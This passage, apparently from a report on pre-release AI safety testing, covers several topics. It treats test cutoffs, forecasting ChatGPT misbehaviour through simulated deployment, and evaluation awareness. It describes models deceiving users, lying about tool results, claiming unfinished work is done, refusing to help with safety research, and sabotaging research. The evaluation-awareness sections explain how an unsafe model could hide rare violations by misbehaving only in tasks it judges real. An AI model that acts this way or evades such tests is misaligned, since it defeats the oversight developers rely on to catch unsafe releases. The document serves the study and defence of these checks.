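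If a developer uses a test with a validity of 0.5 to reject only the worst-scoring tenth of candidates, it removes just a third of the unsafe ones. Taylor and Russell found that a test of given validity becomes more useful as the employer accepts a smaller share of applicants, but a developer that accepts a smaller share of models also fails more safe ones.

Assume that passing an unsafe model is 50 times as bad as failing a safe one. With a test validity of 0.5, passing half of the candidates has an expected loss of 1.23 per candidate, compared with 0.90 for failing every model. Passing only the top-scoring tenth reduces the loss to 0.84 but fails 89% of safe models. With a validity of 0.7, passing half of the candidates has an expected loss of 0.67.

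The base rate, meaning the share of candidate models that are unsafe, matters just as much. If a test has a validity of 0.5 and only the best-scoring tenth of candidates pass, 0.7% of the passed models are unsafe when the base rate is 10%, but 16% are unsafe when it is 50%. Whether a given validity is good enough therefore depends on both the base rate and the share of models that will pass.

### Forecasting ChatGPT's misbehaviour before release

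*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compares forecasts of how OpenAI's models would behave with how they behaved after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the candidate model write the next reply. Because the conversations are real, models seldom identify them as tests.

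An AI grader checked the replies for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, and nine were forms of misalignment, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool had returned. The share of replies showing each behaviour was its forecast rate. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real replies.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four launches in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The main forecasts were for GPT-5.4. The team registered them on 6 March, before the release, and revised them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

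Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common than in the previous model. They compared it, for disallowed content only, with "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

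The two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of these concerned extremism, where the challenging prompts produced no violations from any model and so could not reveal a change. That is a weakness of such prompts, but five cases are too few to show how large the simulation's advantage is. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

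The study also compared forecast rates with actual rates across 60 pairs (20 behaviours for each of three models), and the two correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had, did about as well as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better, so the study found no support for its main hypothesis (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate than the challenging prompts for six of nine kinds of disallowed content, but that result isn't confirmatory because the team corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

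The simulation beat the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Lying about tools, for example, rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 replies, and the simulation had forecast 198. Inventing facts rose only from 268 to 322, but the simulation had forecast 127. Large changes matter most for a release decision, so this is a good reason to run the simulation. But a developer can't tell in advance which behaviours will change a lot, so it can't pick the better forecast for each one.

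The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. In the running example, an error of that size would make an unsafe model look safer than the safe one.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product accurately. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so any remaining difference from the actual rates had to come from the simulation. Simulation error was the main cause of the largest forecast errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because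 a developer can improve its simulation more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

For the typical behaviour, the rate also varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI's updates to its models' instructions may explain some of this. A developer that checks a forecast against a single week of deployment could therefore judge it a success or a failure depending on the week.

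Some of the agreement between forecasts and outcomes could come from the grader, because the same grader produced both. Many of the behaviours occurred in fewer than 20 of 100,000 replies. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies would add about 10 false flags per 100,000 to both figures, and these would account for part of the agreement. The team had validated its graders for earlier work but notes that they may be imperfect.

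OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The rates in the running case are well above that limit, but it concerns agents, and the forecasts above concern chat. Agents are harder to simulate because what they do depends on files, websites and other things outside the conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

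Williams and colleagues used another AI model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool responses, among other help. An AI judge then saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without the extra help, so it could hardly tell them apart. This shows only that the simulation looks realistic to one AI judge. Checking whether forecasts for agents come true would still require comparing them with later outcomes, as the team did for chat.

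### Predicting behaviours is not the same as ranking models

The correlation of 0.91 is less informative for a release decision than it looks. Because some behaviours are common in every model and others are rare in all of them, any forecast that captures this pattern will correlate strongly with the outcomes, even if it gives no information about how models differ.

An invented example with two models shows how far this can go. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

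| | Test rate | Deployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts, model A | 200 | 300 |
| Inventing facts, model B | 300 | 200 |
| Extremism, model A | 2 | 3 |
| Extremism, model B | 3 | 2 |

The test ranks the two models in the wrong order on both behaviours. Its results still correlate with the deployment rates at 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, because each model invents facts far more often than it produces extremist content, both in the test and in deployment.

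For GPT-5.4 too, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the outcomes only slightly better than GPT-5.2's old rates do, even though the old rates contain no information about GPT-5.4. Using the rates that Williams and colleagues list for 20 behaviours, the correlation on a logarithmic scale is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the old rates.

Developers use a cutoff to compare different models on the same behaviour. To know whether it works, they need to check, for each behaviour, whether the models with worse test results also behaved worse after release. The 92% figure for direction of change comes closer to this check than the correlation does, but it compares only neighbouring models from one developer.

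### What outside evaluators can predict

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether evaluators could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead. The users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to ChatGPT. Five OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, and an AI grader checked the replies for 19 behaviours.

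The resulting rates correlated with actual ChatGPT rates at 0.65 across behaviours and models, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rates. Williams and colleagues compared two sets of forecasts for three of the models. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models separately on each behaviour, which is the comparison that matters for a cutoff. The WildChat and ChatGPT rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, so old public conversations can reveal differences between models, but not reliably. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

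A model's private reasoning helps a grader recognise deception, but outsiders also usually can't read it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, though the error for one behaviour, concealing uncertainty, became about three times as large.

For six behaviours connected with tool use and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work, WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so evaluators should not rely on it to test whether agents overstep their authority.

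Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers by how often an AI judge found anything wrong with their replies. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for drawing out serious misbehaviour in long artificial conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order, which is surprising because the WildChat prompts are everyday requests, while Petri sets up high-stakes situations.

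One explanation for the agreement is that everyday conduct reveals how a model will behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that common faults such as making things up or following instructions badly determine much of a model's overall Petri score. In that case, both methods would be measuring general quality, and their agreement would be weak evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour. Neither ranking was checked against the other developers' deployment data, so the agreement is not evidence that either one predicts how those models behave in deployment.

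### Do safety tests share a common factor?

If all safety tests measured one underlying tendency, a developer could run a few and predict the results of the others. Two 2026 studies looked for such a tendency and got very different results.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, collected the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations of behaviours such as deception, flattery and cheating on coding tasks. The average correlation between pairs of evaluations was 0.107, which is weak but higher than the −0.019 to 0.029 expected if the evaluations had nothing in common. The first principal component, the single combination of scores that best separated the models, accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with at most about 21% expected by chance.

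They also tested whether this combination could predict models' results on a new evaluation. They left out one evaluation at a time, calculated the combination from the others, and compared it with the models' results on the one left out. The average correlation was 0.288. EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks did not correlate strongly with each other, even though both are meant to measure cheating.

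Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found much stronger agreement. They tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.540, and the first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variation. They compare this with the general factor in human intelligence, where people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Self-preservation was the exception, with a slight negative relationship to the general factor.

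The choice of models probably explains part of the difference. Petrova and Burden included models of very different quality, with overall scores from 2.92 to 4.66 out of 5, whereas Jagadeesh and colleagues studied one developer's models. If a common factor produces the correlation of 0.54, the correlation would fall to about 0.11 among models that varied only a third as much on that factor. The lower figure is therefore the better guide for a developer choosing between its own recent candidates.

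The tests also differed. Petrova and Burden used one collection of scenarios and one AI judge, so any bias in the judge, such as favouring a particular style of reply, could raise or lower a model's scores on all 37 behaviours together. Jagadeesh and colleagues used evaluations from many sources, with different formats and graders. This makes a shared bias less likely but adds noise that weakens real correlations, and neither study can separate these effects.

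The general factor may partly reflect capability. It correlated at 0.72 with a capability index across the 19 models that had an index score. When Jagadeesh and colleagues removed the part of each evaluation score that capability could explain, the average correlation between evaluations fell from 0.107 to 0.063. A newer model could therefore do better on many safety tests because it is more capable, without being less inclined to overstep.

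Even the higher figure would not let one test replace another. With a correlation of 0.5, failing the worst 10% of models on one test still leaves 7.5% of the remaining models unsafe on the other, compared with 10% before. Correlations between tests, however strong, also don't show that any of the tests predicts conduct after release. Petrova and Burden leave the comparison of test results with incident reports and user complaints to future work.

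### Testing the model or the whole system

People use a model through software that gives it instructions, tools and limits. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that tests of the model by itself can't support claims about the product. They describe deployed behaviour as a function of the model, the surrounding software and the context, which includes the users, the task and the human oversight. A test that varies only the model can't show how the software and context will affect behaviour.

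They give the example of two medical advice services that use the same model. One passes the user's question straight to the model, while the other first makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. When a user asks about a drug interaction, the first service answers at once and the second waits until it has the missing facts. Any test of the model alone would give both services the same score.

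This proves that a model's score doesn't determine how a product behaves, but it doesn't show how wrong a prediction based on that score would be. That error has to be measured, because the software may make little difference in some cases and a very large one in others. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands.

Evaluators who test a model alone may not be able to apply a standard correction for the software used with it, because a correction that is right for one model can be wrong for another. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models the same four sets of instructions and had people score, from 0 to 2, how well the responses helped users to check them. One set raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every set. The experiment had only 15 transcripts for each combination of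 model and instructions, and it measured how well responses supported checking rather than misbehaviour.

Results can also depend on how the evaluator accesses the model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT website with the API that programmers use, with and without web search. Turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and on one benchmark it reversed whether the website or the API did better.

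The main objection to testing whole systems is that if every developer tests its model inside its own product, nobody can tell whether a better result comes from the model or the product. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that evaluators could run every model in the same few standard set-ups and report which ones they used. That would help a regulator compare developers. A developer deciding whether to release a model can more easily test it inside the software it will ship with. The developer still has to allow for differences between its test tasks and what users will ask for, and to test again if it changes the software.

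### Adjusting the cutoff when the rates differ

Suppose the developer finds that its past models misbehaved three times as often in deployment as on the test. Safe and unsafe are defined by how often a model oversteps in deployment, so the developer has to convert those rates into test rates before calculating the cutoff. An unsafe model, which oversteps in 1 of 1,000 deployed tasks, would overstep in 1 of 3,000 test tasks, and a safe one in 1 of 30,000. The 3,000-task test therefore provides only as much evidence as 1,000 deployed tasks would.

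The table gives the cutoff on the 3,000-task test for three such factors, at the usual base rate of 10% and cost ratio of 50.

| Misbehaviour on the test, compared with deployment | Average violations, unsafe model | Average violations, safe model | Fail the model at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third as often | 1 | 0.1 | 0 or more (every model fails) |
| Equally often | 3 | 0.3 | 1 or more |
| Five times as often | 15 | 1.5 | 6 or more |

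In the first row, a model would need about 5,700 clean tasks to pass, three times the usual 1,905. If the developer ignored the difference and passed every model with a clean result on 3,000 tasks, 37% of unsafe models would pass. The developer's expected loss would be 1.93 per candidate, about twice the loss from failing every model.

The third row shows why developers like difficult test scenarios. More violations make it easier to tell the two kinds of model apart, so the expected loss falls from 0.48 to about 0.02. But the developer also has to raise the cutoff, or 78% of safe models will fail. The benefit also depends on the scenarios raising both kinds of model's violation rates by the same factor. If unsafe models committed violations five times as often and safe ones 20 times as often, the two rates would differ by a factor of only 2.5, and the expected loss would be 0.32 even with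 the best cutoff.

A developer can estimate the factor from earlier releases. In OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4, the actual rates were about 1.5 times the forecasts on average (geometric mean). If that factor applied to the running case, 3,000 clean test tasks would provide as much evidence as 2,000 clean deployed ones, just enough for a pass. But the factor varied widely between behaviours, from about 0.7 for self-harm to 21 for calculator hacking, so an average from other behaviours is a weak guide to a new one.

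When the factor is uncertain, the developer can calculate the probability of the result under each plausible value and take a weighted average. Suppose it considers it equally likely that a model misbehaves on the test a third as often as in deployment, equally often, or three times as often. An unsafe model then has a 14% chance of a clean result on 3,000 tasks, and a safe one has a 68% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.20, above the limit of 0.18, so the model would need about 3,400 clean tasks to pass. A more cautious developer could plan for the worst of the three values, a third as often, and require 5,700.

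Running more tasks doesn't help if the test might be unable to provoke the behaviour at all. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this. After 3,000 clean tasks, the probability that the model is unsafe is 1.4% and it passes, but after 30,000 the probability rises to 5.4% and it fails. The longer clean record is less reassuring because even a safe model should overstep about three times in 30,000 tasks, so the absence of any failures suggests that the test isn't working.

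The effect is this strong only because the running case assumes that every model oversteps in at least 1 in 10,000 tasks. A real model with a perfect record might overstep less often than that. To find out, the developer can run the same tasks on its positive control, a model trained to overstep. If that model also gets a clean result, the test is failing to detect overstepping.

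## When the model recognises the test

A test can also miss overstepping when the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves better than it would in use. This usually weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a fail. An unsafe model that hides some of its violations is more likely to pass, but any violation it still commits is real.

### What a clean result proves if the model holds back

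Suppose the unsafe model in the running case holds back in half of the test runs where it would otherwise commit a violation, so its violation rate in the test falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Suppose the safe model's rate stays at 1 in 10,000, because its violations are mistakes it would make in any setting. The table shows how much evidence a clean result on 3,000 tasks then provides, and how many tasks a model would need to complete without a violation to pass the evaluation.

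| Violations held back | Unsafe model's test rate | Unsafe models with a clean result | Chance that a model with a clean result is unsafe | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.7% | 1,905 |
| 25% | 1 in 1,333 | 11% | 1.6% | 2,640 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 3.2% | 4,290 |
| 75% | 1 in 4,000 | 47% | 6.6% | 11,430 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 10% | No number is enough |

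An unsafe model that holds back 90% of its violations during the test commits exactly as many as a safe one. Every result is then equally likely from either model, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A clean result leaves the chance that the model is unsafe at the 10% base rate, whether the developer runs 3,000 tasks or 3 million. If the model held back 95%, a clean result on 3,000 tasks would raise that chance to about 11%, because unsafe models would produce clean results more often than safe ones.

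Test recognition makes passes less reliable sooner than it does fails. If unsafe models hold back half their violations, the chance that a passed model is unsafe rises from 0.7% to 3.2%, while the chance that a failed model is unsafe drops only from 29% to 25%. If they hold back 90%, neither result is evidence of whether a model is safe, but a fail is uninformative only because safe models in this example also overstep occasionally. If the violation is something a safe model would almost never do, such as planting a back door, one confirmed case is strong evidence that the model is unsafe, however well it behaves in other runs.

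A fail can also be misleading if the model recognises the test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. A developer might then hold back a model for behaviour it would show only in a test.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so in its written reasoning, and acting on it. Only acting on it changes the test result. If a model recognises 99% of test tasks and this prevents a tenth of the violations it would otherwise have committed in them, it needs about 2,140 tasks without a violation to pass, or about 190,000 if recognition prevents nine-tenths of those violations.

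Williams and colleagues measured recognition in GPT-5.2 by giving finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. Other AI monitors checked the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how its work will be checked or scored.

| Source of transcripts | Classed as a test | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
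|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

The detector relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. It also had the whole transcript and was asked directly whether the task was a test. A model in the middle of a task may never assess this. The figures near 100% therefore show what GPT-5.2 can recognise when prompted, not how often recognition affects its behaviour.

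The 26.8% rate of stated awareness is an average over 15 sets of scheming tests, and nearly all of it comes from one large set about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the rate was 43.7%. In 12 of the other 14 sets it was below 3%. A monitor also rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how strongly stated awareness influenced the model's decisions. The average was 1.14 in the scheming tests and below 0.001 in real traffic. These ratings are based on the model's own account of its reasoning, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes awareness and measures the effect.

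A model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it hasn't recognised one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models. A simple classifier could use each model's internal activity to tell test prompts from real chats fairly well, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of awareness. The models were hardly more likely to mention testing when their internal activity made a prompt look most like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore treats stated awareness as a lower bound on recognition. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a case in which Anthropic's Mythos model acted as if it recognised a test, with no trace of this in its reasoning.

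Frequent statements by a model that it is being tested are a more useful warning. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model made such statements so often.

### The UK institute's sabotage tests

Souly and colleagues tried to remove the clues that reveal a test. Their tests imitated Claude Code at work inside an AI company, with realistic tools and instructions. To check how realistic the tests were, they took ordinary tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code, ran them in the test environment, and asked models which of two transcripts came from the test. Most models did no better than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

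The same environment was much less convincing when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research. Models could reliably tell these transcripts from real use, often because the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Making the environment more realistic doesn't solve this problem, because the task itself reveals that it is a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was.

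Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of recognition need not invalidate a test, because the same sensitive tasks would also make the model suspicious in deployment, and it would hold back as often there as in the test. This is right as long as the model can't find better evidence in deployment that the situation is real. Nobody can check that yet for tasks that models rarely do in real use.

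The four models committed no confirmed sabotage, but developers of similar models should not count every run as a valid trial. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to help with the safety research, and a model that openly refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it secretly. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught.

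The institute's results show again that how often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how well it recognises tests. With reasoning switched on, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%, yet Opus was slightly better at identifying tests when asked. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but the institute couldn't read its full reasoning.

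### How much awareness changes behaviour

Researchers can measure the effect directly by raising or lowering a model's awareness that it is being tested and repeating the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the result, reports that the model then voiced less awareness of being tested and showed more misaligned behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that misaligned behaviour increased only in some cases.

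*Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far models' own values bias their answers. It made models aware of the test by beginning each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced bias in almost all the models that received it. This suggests that the models had not already been acting on an unspoken suspicion that they were being tested, because if they had, the note should have made little difference.

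The effect of recognising a test depends on the purpose the model infers for it. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied how often the open model Qwen3-32B complied with prompts from a safety dataset. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. Inserting either idea into the model's reasoning shifted compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases, so the ideas helped cause the difference.

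Other studies found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. *The prompt is the tell not the reasoning trace* retracts its author's earlier finding that stated awareness changed one model's behaviour by 22 percentage points, because the effect disappeared in a new sample. Across six models, human labels of which prompts were tests predicted refusals better than stated awareness did. That doesn't show that the models recognised the tests, since test prompts may be more objectionable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it examined the change in behaviour in depth for just one model.

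Because these results vary so much, a developer can't borrow a figure from another model, and may not even be able to reuse one from an earlier version of its own model. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled an open model's stated awareness of being tested.

The developer can run its own experiment on the candidate by lowering its awareness of the test. If the violation rate doubles, that awareness was suppressing at least half of the violations the model would otherwise commit. But a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 is too low to detect a doubling with 3,000 tasks per run, because the developer would expect about 1.5 violations in one run and 3 in the other. It would have to measure the effect on a more common kind of misbehaviour, or on its positive control, and assume that lowering awareness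 affects the candidate's rare violations in the same way.

### Can behaviour alone reveal a model that hides?

Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that behavioural tests can't distinguish an aligned model from one that only behaves well under test. The proof uses two models that respond identically in every situation the test covers but differently elsewhere. Because the evaluator follows the same procedure with both models and both reply in the same way, every transcript is equally probable from either. No analysis of the transcripts can therefore tell the two apart.

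The proof assumes that the test covers a finite set of situations, that models can respond to signs of a test, and that such a pair of models exists. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption.

To show that such models are possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to output a "refuse" label when its instructions identified the setting as an evaluation and a "comply" label when they identified it as deployment. The model gave the correct label for every new request when the instructions exactly matched those used in training. This shows that a model with two modes is easy to build, but not that ordinary training produces one. Rewording the instructions didn't expose the hidden mode. The model output "comply" only once in 2,880 runs, although about two-thirds of its outputs contained neither label, which would have alerted a careful evaluator.

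A release decision depends on how many unsafe models behave exactly like safe ones in every test, which the proof doesn't address. Suppose the other unsafe models hide nothing. A long enough test catches all of them, so the likelihood ratio of a pass falls towards the share of unsafe models that hide perfectly. The limit for this ratio is 0.18, so the developer can still rely on a very long test if fewer than 18% of unsafe models hide perfectly, or on a clean result from the 3,000-task test if fewer than about 12% do. Santos-Grueiro also stresses that behavioural tests remain informative.

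The argument also requires a cue that lets the model tell test tasks from deployed ones. Without one, the model could not overstep at different rates in the two. Santos-Grueiro formalises this by bounding the difference in behaviour by how much information the model has about whether it is in a test.

A model can hide rare misbehaviour even if it can barely tell tests from real tasks. To reduce its violation rate in tests from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, it has to change its conduct in only 9 of 10,000 tasks. In principle, it could do this even if its best guesses about which tasks were tests were right just 50.05% of the time, as long as it overstepped only in the few tasks that it could tell were probably real. The near-chance results on the UK institute's ordinary tasks are encouraging, but they can't rule out a model that misbehaves only in those few tasks.

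### Realistic tests and evidence from inside the model

In Santos-Grueiro's simulation of an agent crossing a lava field, all the test layouts had guardrails. An agent that behaved well only near guardrails failed in 0.008% of them, about as rarely as a reliable agent. In deployment, where half the layouts had no guardrails, it failed 48% of the time. Ten layouts drawn at random from deployment would have exposed it with 99.9% probability. To estimate an overall misbehaviour rate, a developer needs a representative sample of situations that the model can't identify as a test, but it doesn't have to test every situation.

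For chat, simulated deployment comes close to reproducing real use. Suppose GPT-5.2 avoided violations whenever the detector would class a conversation as a test. Traditional tests would then hide at least 98.9% of its violations, more than enough to make an unsafe model in the running case look safer than a safe one. In simulated deployment, GPT-5.2 would hold back about as often as in real use, so the measured rate would still be roughly right. Simulated deployment works less well for rare, high-stakes tasks, which a sample of past traffic may not contain.

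Telling a model that it is deployed is a weaker remedy than telling it that it is not being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that outputs a marker when it recognises a test. A note saying that the situation was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but a note saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

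Santos-Grueiro's proof covers only behaviour, so evidence from inside the model can help. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that a classifier reading the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B correctly identified current safety evaluations as tests. A developer could use such a classifier to find and replace the least convincing tasks in an evaluation, without relying on the model's output to mention that it may be a test.

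The developer can also repeat the test after lowering the model's awareness that it is being tested. If this reduced the share of violations that an unsafe model holds back from 90% to 50%, about 4,290 clean tasks would be enough for a pass, whereas no number was enough before. But the intervention may not reduce the awareness that matters. Zhuang and Aranguri found that overall stated awareness can fall while the part concerned with safety stays the same. The intervention can also damage the model. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, strong changes to internal activity made Qwen3-32B return empty responses. If violations increase, the developer should check whether an equally strong random change also increases them before attributing them to hidden misbehaviour.

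### When a lower cutoff helps

If unsafe models commit fewer violations when they recognise the test, the developer can compensate by lowering the cutoff. The table shows the best cutoff for a 10,000-task test at the usual base rate and cost ratio, and compares its expected loss with that of the original four-violation cutoff.

| Violations held back | Best cutoff: fail the model at | Expected loss, best cutoff | Expected loss, original cutoff |
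|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or more | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25% | 3 or more | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 2 or more | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| 75% | 0 or more (every model fails) | 0.90 | 3.81 |
| 90% | 0 or more (every model fails) | 0.90 | 4.92 |

At 50% recognition, lowering the cutoff from four violations to two cuts the share of unsafe models that pass from 27% to 4%, but raises the share of safe models that fail from 2% to 26%. At 75%, the developer also needs a longer test. With 30,000 tasks and a cutoff of four violations, the expected loss is 0.61, which is lower than the loss from failing every model. At 90%, no combination of cutoff and test length does better than failing every model, because safe and unsafe models produce the same results.

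The developer will rarely know which row applies, and a modest doubt can be enough to rule out a pass. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that unsafe models hold back 90% of their violations. No matter how long the test is, the likelihood ratio of any result is then at least 0.2, which is above the limit of 0.18. The developer can't pass a model based on this test until other evidence, such as a more realistic test or a repeat with the model's test awareness lowered, brings that chance below 18%.

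## Borderline results, retests and evidence after release

In the running example, a model that commits one violation in 3,000 tasks fails, although it has only about a 7% chance of being unsafe. The developer could run more tasks before deciding, as long as it sets the stopping rules in advance.

### Pass, fail or test further

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for quality control in factories. The tester updates the likelihood ratio after every observation and compares it with two boundaries:

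fail if likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − false-pass rate) ÷ false-fail rate

pass if likelihood ratio ≤ false-pass rate ÷ (1 − false-fail rate)

Testing continues while the ratio is between the boundaries. The developer chooses the false-fail rate and the false-pass rate (the share of unsafe models that pass) in advance. If both are 3%, a model fails when the ratio reaches about 32 and passes when it drops to about 0.031.

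Each violation multiplies the ratio by 10 and each clean task multiplies it by 0.9991, so it takes about 2,560 clean tasks to cancel out one violation. The table shows a model whose only violation comes on task 1,800.

| Tasks so far | Violations | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is unsafe | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.41 | 4.3% | Test further |
| 1,800 | 1 | 2.0 | 18% | Test further |
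| 4,000 | 1 | 0.27 | 2.9% | Test further |
| 6,419 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.3% | Pass |

With no violations, the model would have passed after 3,861 tasks. It would have failed if a second violation had come within the first 1,255 tasks, or a third within the first 3,813.

On average, this procedure takes about 5,000 tasks for a safe model and 2,900 for an unsafe one. Across all the developer's candidates, the average is about 4,800, roughly a third fewer than the 7,021 tasks in the fixed test, which has similar error rates. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. In many cases, the procedure needs at most half as many observations as a fixed test, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*.

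The proof applies to a choice between two exact rates, but a real model's rate can fall between them. If a model oversteps in 1 of 2,560 tasks, its results tend towards neither boundary. Reaching a decision would take about 7,100 tasks on average, and about a fifth of such models would still be undecided after 9,000. The developer should therefore set a maximum number of tasks and use the ordinary limit of 0.18 to decide any model that reaches it.

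The pass boundary has to be stricter than the 0.18 limit because the developer checks the ratio repeatedly. If the developer kept testing every model until its ratio dropped below 0.18 and then passed it, about 18% of unsafe models would pass by chance. The expected loss would then be 0.90 per candidate, the same as for failing every model.

Further testing is worth its cost when it is likely enough to change the decision. Failing the model with one violation in 3,000 tasks now has an expected loss of 0.93. If the developer runs another 3,000 tasks and passes the model only if they are all clean, the expected loss drops to 0.41. At $140,000 for a false fail, the extra tasks reduce the expected loss by about $72,000, or $24 per task. If they take a day to run, they also delay a safe model, which costs $10,000 on the earlier estimates.

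By contrast, releasing a model with 6,000 clean tasks has an expected loss of about 0.025, or $3,500, so even a perfect further test could not save more than that.

### Testing until the model passes

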